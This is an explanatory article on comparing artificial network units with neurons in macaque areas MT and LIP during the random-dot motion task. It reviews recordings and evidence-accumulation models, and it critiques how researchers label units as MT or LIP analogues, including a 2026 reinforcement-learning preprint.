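# Comparing artificial network units with neurons in cortical areas MT and LIP

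## The random-dot task, areas MT and LIP, and artificial units

Area MT (the middle temporal area, or V5) and area LIP (the lateral intraparietal area) are regions of the primate cerebral cortex, well known from experiments in which monkeys judge the direction of moving dots. MT is part of the visual system, and most of its neurons each respond best to motion in one direction. LIP, in the parietal lobe, receives direct connections from MT, and many of its neurons fire while the animal plans to move its eyes to a particular place. In the textbook account, MT signals the motion present at each moment, and LIP adds up that signal until the animal can choose.

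Artificial neural networks can learn the same kind of judgement, and researchers often report that some units in these networks resemble MT neurons and others resemble LIP neurons. A unit is one element of an artificial network, and its activity is a single number at each time step. An analogue is a unit or layer that someone says plays the role of a brain area, whether or not the evidence supports it. Judging such a claim requires some knowledge of the monkey experiments and of what the artificial units can compute.

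### The task

In the random-dot task, a monkey keeps its gaze on a central spot while dots flicker in a circular patch of the screen. Some of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest jump to random places. The monkey reports the direction with a saccade (a rapid eye movement) to one of two targets, and gets a drink if it is correct.

Coherence, the share of dots that move together, determines how strong the motion is. Shadlen and Newsome (2001), in *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, showed each dot for one video frame and replotted it 50 milliseconds later, either shifted along the direction of motion or at a random location. At 50% coherence, each dot had an equal chance of either. The computer makes a new random choice each time, so no dot carries the signal for long. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis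 of Visual Motion*, used a similar display and called coherence "correlation". They calculated that below about 10%, almost no dot remains a signal dot for more than two presentations. Tracking a single dot is therefore useless, and the observer has to pool many brief motions over space and time, which makes the task suitable for studying how evidence adds up.

Accuracy climbs from 50% (guessing) towards 100% as coherence C rises, and experimenters usually fit it with the curve

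p(correct) = 1 − 0.5 · exp(−(C/α)^β)

where β sets the steepness and α is the threshold. At C = α the formula gives 82% correct. The median threshold in Shadlen and Newsome's experiments was 13.1% coherence.

The task has two main versions. In the fixed-duration version, the experimenter decides how long the dots stay on. Britten and colleagues showed them for 2 seconds. Shadlen and Newsome showed them for 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, then made the monkey wait through a delay before it could respond. The delay separates the viewing from the movement but doesn't show when the monkey decided. In the reaction-time version, the monkey may move its eyes as soon as it is ready. The main recordings with this version come from a 2002 paper by Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen. Boahen (2013) reproduces large parts of that paper in *BioE332 Lecture 2*. For correct choices of one of the two targets, the average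 reaction time was 409 milliseconds at 51.2% coherence, 672 at 12.8% and 795 at 3.2%.

A monkey may reach its decision well before the viewing period ends. Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003), in *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*, point out that monkeys alternating between two versions of the task did slightly worse when they viewed the dots for a full second than when they responded at will, after 680 milliseconds on average. If they had used the whole second, they should have done clearly better. They probably stopped taking in evidence once they had enough. An artificial network may also settle on its decision much earlier than the last time step, even if researchers read its answer only then.

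A newer variant of the task separates when monkeys finish deciding from which direction they choose. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, monkeys first looked at a neutral target to end the motion, then reported its direction with a second saccade.

Trials at 0% coherence contain no net motion and have no right answer. The monkey must still choose, so the experimenter rewards a random half of these trials. If a neuron fires differently before the two choices on these trials, a difference in the direction of motion cannot explain it.

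### What recordings found in MT

Britten and colleagues recorded from 216 MT neurons in three monkeys and matched the size, speed and direction of the dots to each neuron. They measured direction selectivity with the index 1 − N/P, where P is the response to motion in the neuron's preferred direction and N is the response to motion in the opposite, or null, direction. A neuron that fires 60 spikes for preferred motion and 15 for null motion scores 0.75. The scores centred on about 1, so a typical neuron in the sample hardly responded to null motion.

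An MT neuron fires a large burst when the dots appear, then settles at a sustained rate that depends on the strength and direction of the motion. This rate rises with coherence when the dots move in the neuron's preferred direction and falls when they move in the null direction, though Huk and Meister (2012), in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, note that the fall is shallower than the rise. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1993), in *Responses of neurons in macaque MT to stochastic motion signals*, found an approximately linear relation between rate and coherence in many cells. Where cells departed from it, the curve bent upwards as often as downwards. A curved response therefore doesn't by itself make an artificial unit unlike an MT neuron, although textbooks call the relation linear.

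The spike counts of a single MT neuron can indicate the direction of motion almost as accurately as the monkey judges it. Britten and colleagues calculated how well an ideal observer would judge the direction using only the spike counts of one neuron and an imagined partner with the opposite preference. The neuron's threshold was on average 1.19 times the monkey's, and for 109 of the 216 neurons the two accuracy curves were statistically indistinguishable. But a single neuron's spike count is a weak predictor of the monkey's choice on a single trial. When the same stimulus repeats, the neuron tends to fire slightly more before choices of its preferred direction. According to the figures that Mazurek and colleagues review, a guess based on its spike count would be right only 54 to 59% of the time.

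Earlier experiments, summarised by Shadlen and Newsome (1996) in *Motion perception*, also provide evidence that the monkey uses these signals. Inactivating MT impaired performance on the task, and electrically stimulating a cluster of MT cells biased the monkey's choices towards the direction those cells prefer.

### What recordings found in LIP

An LIP neuron has a response field, the region of space in which a stimulus or a planned eye movement changes its firing. Experimenters place one choice target inside this field and keep the other target, and usually the dots, outside it. Choosing a direction then means planning a saccade either into the field or away from it.

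Shadlen and Newsome recorded from 104 such neurons, selected for sustained firing before delayed saccades. From about 175 milliseconds after motion onset, the average firing rate rose on trials in which the monkey went on to choose the target in the field and fell on the others. Stronger motion produced an earlier and larger change. By the time of the saccade, the average rate barely varied with motion strength and reflected only which target the monkey had chosen.

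Roitman and Shadlen recorded from 54 neurons in the reaction-time task and measured the build-up slope, the speed at which activity rises or falls after motion onset. For choices into the response field, the slope ranged from 21.5 spikes per second squared at 0% coherence to 88.8 at 51.2%, though the upper estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 49.2 to 128.3. The slope at 0% is above zero because the average includes only trials on which the monkey chose the target in the field, and chance fluctuations will mostly have favoured that target on those trials. Just before a saccade into the field, the firing rate reached the same level at every coherence. Before a saccade away from the field, it was still lower for stronger motion.

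Shadlen and Newsome (1996) argued that this activity in LIP is neither a purely sensory response nor purely a command to move the eyes. LIP firing predicted the choice even at 0% coherence, which a purely sensory signal would not do. A pure movement command would not explain why firing depended on coherence when the saccade was the same, or why, at 6.4% coherence, it predicted choices less well on error trials than on correct ones. That leaves something in between, usually interpreted as accumulated evidence, though researchers still dispute what LIP activity means.

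### Accumulation as a formula

Momentary evidence, e(t), is the motion signal available at one instant. Take it to be the difference between the activity of a pool of MT neurons preferring rightward motion and that of a pool preferring leftward motion. Accumulated evidence, E(t), is the running total since the motion began:

E(t) = e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t) = E(t − 1) + e(t)

A decision bound is the level at which the process stops. With two bounds, +B and −B, the rule is to choose right as soon as E(t) reaches +B and left as soon as it reaches −B. If a fixed-duration trial ends before E(t) reaches either bound, the sign of E determines the choice.

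Because MT responses are linear in coherence, the average of e(t) is proportional to coherence. Suppose that during rightward motion at coherence C, the right pool fires at μ + aC and the left pool at μ − bC. The difference is (a + b)C, which is proportional to C even though b is smaller than a in MT. Before any bound stops the accumulation, the average total after t steps is (a + b)Ct, which rises linearly with time at a rate proportional to coherence.

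Here is one trial of weak rightward motion, with invented spike counts, steps of 50 milliseconds and a bound of 10.

| Step | Right pool | Left pool | Momentary evidence e | Accumulated evidence E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | +4 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | +1 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | −3 | 4 |
| 6 | 14 | 9 | +5 | 9 |
| 7 | 12 | 9 | +3 | 12 |

The total passes 10 at step 7, so the choice is "right" after 350 milliseconds. Mazurek and colleagues use an average of about 300 milliseconds for the signal to reach the cortex and for the eyes to start moving, and adding this gives a reaction time of about 650 milliseconds. Two of the seven samples pointed the wrong way, but the total still reached the correct bound. A bound of 3 would have ended the trial at step 1, but a first sample of −3 would then have produced an error. Strong motion worth 5 per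 step would reach the bound of 10 in two steps. An MT-like unit should follow one of the pool columns, and an LIP-like unit for the right-hand target should follow the last column.

Mazurek and colleagues built a simulation on this plan with two groups of model LIP neurons. Each group starts near 40 spikes per second and adds up the MT difference, with opposite signs for the two groups. The first to reach a shared bound of 55 determines the choice. That rise corresponds to a net excess of only about three spikes per MT neuron. The only parameter they fitted to the monkeys' behaviour was the height of the bound, which they chose to match overall accuracy. The simulation then came close to the average reaction times on correct trials and reproduced the ramps in LIP. However, the model's errors were faster than its correct choices, which was not true of the monkeys' errors.

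### Three kinds of artificial unit

A convolutional unit takes a weighted sum over a small patch of its input and passes the result through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The network applies the same weights at every position, producing a map of units that have the same preference but respond to different places. For the unit to signal motion, its patch must also cover a time window of at least two video frames. The unit retains nothing from before this window, so it is a natural candidate for an MT analogue, but it cannot keep a running total for longer than the window lasts.

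A recurrent unit receives, besides its current input, the activity of the recurrent units at the previous time step. Reduced to one unit connected to itself, with input x and activity h, the rule is

h(t) = f(w · x(t) + u · h(t − 1))

If f leaves its argument unchanged and w and u both equal 1, this is exactly the accumulation formula. If u is 0.9, the total leaks. A constant input of 1 then gives 1, 1.9, and 2.71 on the first three steps, and the activity eventually levels off at 10. In a real network, many units feed one another, so the running total may exist only in their combined activity.

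An LSTM unit (for "long short-term memory") is a recurrent unit with a separate store, the cell state c, and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step:

c(t) = forget gate · c(t − 1) + input gate · new value

h(t) = output gate · tanh(c(t))

With the forget and input gates at 1, the cell state c is an exact running total of the new values. The unit also has an output, h, so anyone comparing the unit with a neuron has to say whether they used c or h. The choice matters because h depends on the tanh of c, which flattens out as c grows. When c rises from 2 to 3 with the output gate fully open, h rises only from 0.96 to 0.995. A plot of h alone could therefore look like activity that has reached a decision bound while c is still accumulating.

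### Three meanings of "like an MT neuron"

The claim that a unit is like an MT neuron may mean only that their activity changes in the same way in response to the same stimuli. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* supports this kind of comparison. The researchers tested individual "MT units" in a network called MotionNet with dots moving at eight speeds in the preferred and nonpreferred directions, and compared the results with published recordings from macaques.

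A stronger claim is similar computation, meaning that the unit arrives at its response by the same operations on its inputs. Huk and Meister argue that LIP firing that rises and falls with the presumed accumulation of evidence is a neural correlate, which does not show what drives the neurons or how they transform their inputs. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on a noisy perceptual discrimination by rewarding them for their choices. The networks came to trade speed for accuracy and to change their minds when new information arrived, and their internal dynamics suggested decision mechanisms similar to those in primates. Matching response curves would not be enough to establish that similarity, because it is a claim about computation.

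Finally, a unit may resemble a neuron in its causal role, meaning that changing the unit's activity changes the network's choices in the way that changing the neuron's activity changes the animal's. For MT, the comparison is with the inactivation and stimulation experiments. For LIP, *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* (Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen, 2006) reports that stimulating clusters of cells with overlapping response fields shifted the monkeys' choices. The equivalent test in a network is to silence a unit, or add to its activity, and count the choices again.

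Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. Suppose a programmer gives a network the coherence instead of the video, as +12.8 for rightward motion and −12.8 for leftward. A unit that copies this number, plus a constant to keep it positive, will be strongly direction selective and respond perfectly linearly to coherence, even though it extracts no motion. A unit that does extract motion from successive frames may have outgoing weights of zero, so that silencing it changes nothing. And silencing a unit with no preference for either direction can reduce accuracy to chance if that unit keeps open the input gates of the units that accumulate evidence.

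## Deciding which units stand for which area

Researchers can produce a unit that they call an MT or LIP analogue in three ways. They can write the neuron's response into the model, train part of a network to produce that response, or train the network on a task that doesn't specify the response and then look for units that show it. The more of the response they supply themselves, the less they can learn from the resemblance. A label alone, such as "MT units" in MotionNet, doesn't show which method they used.

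### Building the response in

Mazurek and colleagues built both areas into their simulation. They gave the model MT neurons average firing rates based on earlier recordings and made the exact spike times random. They also chose the starting level and scale of the model LIP rates to imitate LIP recordings.

The ramps in the model follow from its definition. A running total of the MT difference rises faster for stronger motion, regardless of how LIP neurons behave. The reaction times did test the model, because the researchers had fitted the bound only to accuracy. The model matched them only for correct choices.

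Su, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dynamics Model of Visual Decision-Making*, built a longer chain that runs from the video through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN, the relay between the eye and the cortex), V1 (the primary visual cortex) and MT to LIP. Each of the 5,000 V1 neurons receives input from one LGN "ON" cell, which responds to brightening, and one "OFF" cell, which responds to darkening. The ON cell lies to the left of the OFF cell in one group of V1 neurons and to the right in the other. ON cells respond about 10 milliseconds later than OFF cells, so the order in which a dot crosses the pair affects how strongly the V1 neuron fires. Each V1 group feeds its own group of 400 MT neurons, which feeds its own group of 300 excitatory LIP neurons. The two LIP groups compete through 500 inhibitory neurons, in a circuit based on one that Xiao-Jing Wang proposed in 2002.

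In the simulation, V1 neurons were direction selective and MT neurons more so. LIP activity ramped up at a rate proportional to coherence until one group of neurons suppressed the other. Su and colleagues took the similarity to macaque recordings as evidence that the model is biologically plausible, although they had arranged the V1 inputs to produce direction selectivity and Wang had designed the LIP circuit to ramp and compete. The simulation does show that these parts can together turn pixels into a choice. The model's choices depended more steeply on coherence than those of 36 human participants, with an average slope of 19.3 for the model and 15.1 for the participants.

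Su and colleagues also added current to the MT neurons that prefer leftward motion, which biased the model towards leftward choices, as stimulation does in monkeys. This result was almost inevitable, because those neurons excite the LIP group for leftward choices. Adding current to all the excitatory LIP neurons changed neither the slope nor the decision times. This doesn't conflict with the monkey experiments of Hanks and colleagues, who stimulated clusters of cells with overlapping response fields and so favoured one side of the competition.

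Some models have no MT neurons at all. Trapani, Sheiban and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducing a decision-making network in a virtual visual discrimination task*, rebuilt Wang's circuit and put two generators of random spikes in place of MT. If coherence c is a fraction, positive for motion in a generator's preferred direction and negative for the opposite, its average rate in spikes per second is

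771 · (0.5 + 0.5c)

At 51.2% coherence this gives 583 for preferred motion and 188 for null motion, so the direction selectivity index is 1 − 188/583, or 0.68. By this index, a generator counts as direction selective even though it receives no dots as input. When Trapani and colleagues put the circuit in a virtual robot, a separate program measured the motion in the camera images and used the resulting coherence to set the generators' rates.

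### Training part of the network to give the response

A researcher can impose a response just as firmly through training. *Linking neural population formatting to function* (Ruff, Markman and colleagues, 2025) compared MT with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in decisions and reward. Two monkeys reported the direction of moving dots by looking at a point on a ring. Coloured parts of the ring marked where an accurate answer would earn more or less juice. Both areas carried information about motion and reward. In MT, the two tended to occupy separate dimensions of the population's activity, so either could be recovered without the other, whereas in the prefrontal cortex they overlapped.

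Ruff and colleagues built a network with two recurrent modules. They gave the first module the direction of motion and the locations of the larger and smaller rewards, and trained it to output the direction and the reward locations independently. They then froze its recurrent connections. The second module received the first one's motion output together with the reward locations, and they trained it to predict the reward for each possible choice.

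The first module is MT-like because Ruff and colleagues trained it to be. They acknowledge that both modules mimic the recordings "by construction". The first module also didn't need to extract motion from dots, because its input already specified the direction. The second module is not an LIP analogue, because they modelled it on the prefrontal cortex and its training target was expected reward rather than accumulated evidence.

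The main evidence came from a prediction about effects the network had not been trained to reproduce. Activating a unit in the MT-like module moved choices to a direction between the motion shown and the unit's preferred direction. Activating a unit in the prefrontal-like module produced choices of one direction or the other, and almost never one in between. The researchers then stimulated 50 sites in the monkeys' MT and 33 in the prefrontal cortex, and found the same two effects. An earlier experiment had already shown the averaging in MT, so the prefrontal result was the stronger test.

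### Looking for the response after training

When a network is trained on a task that doesn't specify how its units should respond, their responses are more informative. Wispinski and colleagues, for example, rewarded their networks only for their choices. This approach began with work on area 7a, a neighbour of LIP. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) gives the full account of a study better known from a shorter *Nature* article (Zipser and Andersen, 1988). Andersen and Zipser wanted to know how the brain works out where an object is relative to the head. The position of the image on the retina isn't enough, because the eyes move. If an object appears 20 degrees to the right of where the eyes point, and the eyes point 10 degrees to the left, the object is 10 degrees to the right of straight ahead.

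Neurons in area 7a respond to a flash on a particular part of the retina, but how strongly they respond depends on where the monkey is looking. Andersen and Zipser called this dependence the cell's gain field. In many cells it was roughly planar, meaning that the response changed at a constant rate as the gaze moved horizontally or vertically. Andersen and Zipser found no cell that signalled an object's place relative to the head at every eye position.

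Their network had 100 input units for retinal position and four for eye position. These fed a hidden layer (units between input and output), which fed two or four output units for the location relative to the head. Training started from random weights and used back-propagation, which passes the output error backwards through the network to adjust every weight. Within about 1,000 trials the error fell below 8 degrees, the spacing of the retinal units. The training target did not specify gain fields, yet the hidden units developed roughly planar ones, along with large and oddly shaped receptive fields like those in area 7a.

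Zipser later described the result as unexpected. A single layer of linear units could have added the two positions accurately, so the task did not require a hidden layer. By his account, the hidden units explained the properties of about half the neurons in the area, which seemed to imply that researchers could discover the brain's internal representations without analysing its physiology in detail. A grant application listed by Grantome proposed testing the method on many other cortical areas.

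The match was looser than this suggests. Andersen and Zipser compared receptive fields from the model with those from the recordings, and called the comparison qualitative. They had designed the inputs to resemble cells recorded in area 7a itself. The network never produced the peaked gain fields they found in 22% of the recorded cells, and the most complex recorded receptive fields resembled those of the untrained network. The background activity of the planar cells followed three patterns, which they reproduced mainly with three versions of the network: one with trainable thresholds, one with fixed thresholds and one with a different output code.

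Part of the gain field comes from the unit's activation function, 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the summed input. Suppose a flash adds 1 to x. If x is −4 before the flash, activity rises from 0.018 to 0.047, an increase of 0.029. If the eye-position signal has already raised x to −3, the same flash raises activity from 0.047 to 0.119, an increase of 0.072, which is more than twice as large. A unit with random weights can show the same effect if both signals reach it, so the comparison needs an untrained baseline.

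Critics at the time questioned the networks' realism more than their resemblance to neurons. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, called most of them "unrealistic in important respects". One obvious target was back-propagation, which in a brain would require detailed error signals to travel backwards along axons and through synapses, as Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1990) explained in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*. They trained a similar network with a rule that sends every unit the same number, between 0 and 1, for how close the output came to the right answer. Its hidden units resembled 7a neurons about as closely as those trained with back-propagation. Because both rules produced the resemblance, it doesn't depend on an implausible one, but it also reveals little about how 7a learns.

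*Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992) argues more broadly that hidden units carry only fragments of signals, so examining them one at a time reveals little about what a network does, and that the same is true of neurons. On this view, matching a unit to a neuron would pair two things that nobody understands. Area 7a is a partial counterexample, since the gain fields made sense once researchers knew what the whole network computed.

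Even after open-ended training, a researcher can build the expected result into the comparison by how they choose units. Suppose a network has 200 units whose measured build-up slopes differ only through noise, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the researcher labels the 20 steepest "LIP units", their average slope will be about 1.75, but on fresh trials it will drop to about 0. Choosing whichever layer best predicts recorded neurons carries a similar risk. Shadlen and Newsome selected LIP neurons for sustained firing before delayed saccades, then studied them in the motion task. A network researcher can likewise choose units with one test and study them with another.

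### One layer, one area

A researcher may label a whole layer rather than single units, calling an early layer MT and a later recurrent one LIP. This assumes that the network and the brain divide the computation at the same points.

The brain has more areas than most of these networks have layers. In a network that goes from video to direction in one layer, that layer combines the processing of the LGN, V1 and MT. Its direction selectivity doesn't show whether it resembles V1 or MT, because neurons in both areas are direction selective. Mazurek and colleagues note that neurons in the prefrontal cortex and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, also carry information about the monkey's decision, so a layer with ramping activity could stand for either of these instead of LIP.

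Areas outside the model may also matter. Su and colleagues scanned their participants' brains at rest and found that better performers tended to have a more positive correlation between activity in MT and part of the insula (r = 0.445), and a more negative one between LIP and part of the frontal lobe (r = −0.472). This evidence is weak because they did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Their model includes neither the insula nor the frontal lobe, so they adjusted connection strengths within MT and LIP to imitate the missing influence. Those strengths therefore partly represent the influence of areas outside MT and LIP.

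Connections between layers often run in only one direction. In the model of Su and colleagues, each area receives signals only from the one before it. Yet MT responses in monkeys vary with expected reward, which cannot be determined from the dots. Ruff and colleagues therefore gave their MT-like module the reward locations as an input. In a strictly one-way network without such an input, the MT layer cannot reflect reward or a choice already made in later layers. If its activity predicts the choice across trials with identical stimuli, the cause must be noise that passes forward to later layers.

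A cortical neuron generally either excites or inhibits the cells it contacts, whereas an ordinary artificial unit can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others. Trapani and colleagues used separate populations of 1,600 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons. The inhibitory neurons ramped much like the winning excitatory group but suppressed excitatory neurons, so units with similar ramps can have opposite effects.

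LIP is particularly hard to match to network units because its activity depends on where the eyes will move. Mazurek and colleagues defined their LIP pools by the choice target, but a network with two outputs called "left" and "right" may have no targets in space. If rightward motion always requires the "right" output, a unit that accumulates rightward evidence looks the same as one that prepares the "right" response. The researcher can separate them by varying the targets' positions and giving those positions to the network as input. When the target for rightward motion is on the left, rightward motion should still increase the evidence unit's activity, but it should decrease the activity of a unit that behaves like an LIP neuron with its response field on the right.

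Areas don't correspond exactly even between two brains. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, note that the number of functionally identified areas varies between people, and the number of neocortical neurons by up to a factor of two. They argue that a good comparison should align the same area across individuals and keep different areas apart. Their score for this is

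s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a layer's average dissimilarity to the same layer in other individuals, and b is its average dissimilarity to all the other layers. A researcher can apply it to copies of one network trained from different random weights. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6, and the layer is recognisable from copy to copy. If a is 0.45, the score is only 0.1, and there is little reason to expect a label from one copy to fit the next.

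### Questions to answer before plotting a tuning curve

A tuning curve shows how a unit's activity changes with a property of the stimulus, such as its direction. Before plotting one, a researcher should write down the answers to these questions:

1. Does the network receive video, or a number that already gives the direction or coherence? With a number, no unit can show that it extracts motion.
2. Which responses did someone wire in, copy from recordings or set as a training target? None of these can count as a discovery.
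3. Which result could have come out differently, and what outcome would count against the analogue?
4. What selectivity criterion picked out the units, and which trials remain for testing them?
5. How many versions of the network did the researchers try, and does any single version show all the reported matches?
6. Which other brain areas respond in the same way, and what favours MT or LIP over them?
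7. Does the task ever separate the direction of motion from the response it calls for?
8. Does the same layer have the same properties in a freshly trained copy?

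## A worked case: one network compared with both areas

In a preprint from January 2026, Wispinski and colleagues compared one kind of network with both MT and LIP. The network receives video of moving dots and learns only from rewards for its choices. The researchers wanted to test the theory that primates evolved to accumulate evidence because doing so earns more reward in a noisy, changing world. The theory would gain support if networks under the same pressure also came to accumulate evidence.

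The researchers set four conditions for calling a network "primate-like". It should respond faster and more accurately to stronger motion, and be able to trade speed for accuracy. It should contain units that follow momentary evidence and units that follow accumulated evidence. Changes of mind should appear in both its internal activity and the movements of a simulated arm. They concluded that their networks met all four conditions.

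### From video to choice

The input is a stack of the four most recent video frames, each 55 by 55 pixels. The convolutional layer has 64 kernels, which are small blocks of weights covering 5 by 5 pixels across all four frames. Each kernel produces a 55 by 55 map of values, with negative values set to zero. The network then sums each map, and the 64 sums are the MT analogue. Each sum covers the whole image, so it isn't tied to a location in the visual field, whereas an MT neuron responds to only part of the field.

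A hypothetical kernel shows how such a sum can signal motion. It has a weight of 1 on one pixel of the oldest frame, a weight of 1 on the pixel three places to the right in the newest frame, and an offset of −1. If a dot jumps three pixels to the right between those frames, it falls on both weights at one position of the kernel and gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A dot that jumps to the left never falls on both, so it gives 0. The sum over the map therefore equals the number of dots that jumped to the right. If the network did not replace negative values with zero, the sum would depend only on the number of dots, whatever their direction.

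The 64 sums feed a layer of 128 LSTM units, which is the LIP analogue. This layer also receives the network's previous action, its previous reward, and two signals marking whether the task is on or off. Its output passes through 128 ordinary units to two branches. The "actor" branch gives the probabilities of three actions (left, right and wait), and the "critic" branch estimates the reward still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated.

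Wispinski and colleagues justify this design by citing evidence from MotionNet that convolving stacked frames reproduces key properties of MT. However, *But Still It Moves* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2020) treats MotionNet's convolutional units as V1. Its MT units are the 64 output units, which were trained to report one of eight directions at one of eight speeds. Each output unit combines all 128 of MotionNet's convolutional maps, whereas each sum in the network of Wispinski and colleagues draws on a single map. By that paper's labels, their MT analogue is closer to V1 with its responses summed over space.

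### Task, reward and training

The networks performed the reaction-time version of the random-dot task, at coherences of 0, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6, 51.2 and 100%. Each frame contained only seven dots. In all the tests, the video interleaved three sets of dots, so each dot reappeared three frames later, either three pixels along or at a random place. A stack of four frames is just long enough to contain one such jump.

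This makes a single sample of motion unreliable. At 12.8% coherence, on average 0.9 of the seven dots move with the signal, and the chance that none do is 0.872^7, or 38%.

A correct response while the dots were moving earned a reward of 1, and an incorrect response or waiting earned 0. Rewards at 0% coherence were random, as for the monkeys. The preprint is inconsistent about responses made before or after the motion. Its methods section gives a reward of +0.1, but its task diagram gives a penalty of −0.1, as does an earlier account of the same work, Wispinski's doctoral thesis *Adaptive decision making in dynamic environments by artificial and biological agents* (2023). The value used was probably −0.1. Either way, a network would earn more by waiting for the dots, since even a guess during the motion earns 0.5 on average.

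The discount rate favours fast responses, although the rewards include no direct penalty for slow ones. Each time step multiplies the value of a later reward by 0.99. At 60 steps per second, a reward one second away is worth 0.55 (0.99 to the 60th power) of its full value. Suppose a network would be right 80.3% of the time after one sample and 93.3% after a longer look. The extra accuracy multiplies its expected reward by 1.16, which offsets the discounting over about 15 more steps, or a quarter of a second. When Wispinski and colleagues trained further networks with different discount rates, those that discounted later rewards less were slower and more accurate.

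The researchers trained ten 60 Hz networks and ten 180 Hz networks to respond with simulated saccades. Each network had a different random seed, which set its starting weights and the initial state of the task. A 60 Hz network processes each video frame once and chooses an action. A 180 Hz network does this three times per frame, which gives a finer record of its internal activity but doesn't show it any additional motion. After training, they froze the weights and ran 500 trials for each combination of coherence and direction, always taking the most probable action.

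Wispinski and colleagues built a simple model by hand, with one kernel for leftward motion and one for rightward, that added up the difference between the two over a set number of samples. It was right 80.3% of the time with one sample, 86.2% with two and 89.1% with three. The 60 Hz networks averaged 93.3%, and the researchers inferred that these networks were using several samples. The inference is weak, because networks trained without recurrence also scored above 80.3%. The researchers say that speed and accuracy cannot establish the mechanism, and they examined the networks' units for better evidence.

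### Which units counted as selective

Wispinski and colleagues used linear regression to test each unit's selectivity in all ten 180 Hz saccade networks. They fitted one straight line to the unit's activity as coherence increased for leftward motion and another for rightward motion. They called a unit selective for a direction if the regression for that direction was significant at p < 0.05.

The regression used each convolutional unit's mean activity. For each LSTM unit, it used the change in activity between stimulus onset and the first full step of dot motion. The researchers call this change the build-up slope, but a change over one step cannot show that a unit goes on accumulating.

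Take an invented convolutional unit whose mean activity is 4.85 at 0% coherence. With rightward motion it rises to 4.95 at 51.2% and 5.05 at 100%, and with leftward motion it falls to 4.75 and 4.65. If both lines are significant, the unit counts as selective for both directions. These are the average results for the ten networks:

| Significant regression | Convolutional units (64 per network) | LSTM units (128 per network) |
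|---|---|---|
| Leftward motion only | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Rightward motion only | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Both directions | 63.3% | 66.0% |
| Neither direction | 25.0% | 27.1% |

The first three rows add up to the totals in the preprint's main text, 75% of convolutional units and 72.9% of LSTM units. Wispinski and colleagues interpret the first total as the share of units that respond to momentary evidence, and the second as the share that show "accumulation dynamics". Both totals include units that respond the same way to leftward and rightward motion, and an unknown number that passed the test by chance.

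The invented unit resembles the researchers' example convolutional unit, whose activity is roughly linear in coherence, rising for one direction and falling for the other. But its plotted activity ranges only from 4.6 to 5.1, on an arbitrary scale. Most of that activity is the same whichever way the dots move, so the unit's direction selectivity index can be no more than about 0.1, compared with about 1 for a typical MT neuron.

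The preprint doesn't specify whether an LSTM unit's "activity" means its cell state c or its output h. The researchers probably plotted the cell state, because the output cannot exceed 1 and the activity axis runs to 2.5 in a plot of one LSTM unit from a network that controlled an arm.

### Activity just before the response

Wispinski and colleagues also aligned the LSTM traces to the moment of response, as Roitman and Shadlen had done with LIP neurons. The example unit's average activity rises before one choice and falls before the other, gradually and in proportion to coherence. The exception is at 100% coherence, where, according to Wispinski, the network decided after a single step of motion, so any accumulation shows only on harder trials.

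In some units, activity "appeared to meet or exceed a threshold level" when the network responded. The preprint doesn't report the number of such units or a statistical test for the threshold. The researchers thought the traces best fitted a decision bound that collapses over time, so that a network needs less evidence to respond the longer a trial lasts. This doesn't quite fit the common final level that Roitman and Shadlen found in LIP before saccades into the response field. With a collapsing bound, activity should end at a lower level when motion is weak, because those trials last longer.

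Some evidence for a changing bound in monkeys comes from other areas. In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) added brief pulses of slightly stronger motion while monkeys were deciding. The pulses had less effect when neural activity already strongly favoured one choice. They also had less effect later in the trial, even after the researchers allowed for how strongly the activity favoured a choice. A fixed bound would not explain this separate effect of time.

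### Decoded changes of mind

To look for changes of mind, Wispinski and colleagues trained a decoder on the whole LSTM layer of one representative 180 Hz network. It was a logistic regression that predicted the network's choice from a weighted sum of unit activities:

DV(t) = log[P(right) / P(left)] = β₀ + β₁r₁(t) + β₂r₂(t) + …

Here r₁(t) is the standardised activity of the first unit at time t, and the β values are weights. A positive decision variable (DV) predicts "right" and a negative one "left". The researchers fitted the weights only to activity at the moment of response, then applied them to every other time step.

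The decoder was noisy and slightly biased, with an average DV of 2.2 at motion onset, so they did not count every change of sign as a change of mind. On a trial that ended with "left", they required the DV to have been above 12.2 for at least four consecutive steps, or 22 milliseconds. By this measure, changes of mind were more common when the motion was weak, and more of them corrected a mistake than introduced one.

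Taken literally, a DV of 12.2 gives odds of about 200,000 to 1 that the network will choose "right". If those odds were accurate, a few thousand trials should contain almost no reversals, yet there were enough to analyse. So early in a trial, the DV is not a reliable estimate of the final choice. Peixoto and colleagues had tested the DV's accuracy in their monkeys by stopping the dots as soon as it reached a chosen value and asking for a decision. Over 5,876 trials, the choices matched the predicted odds to within 2 percentage points on average. The same test would be easy to run on a network, but the preprint doesn't report one.

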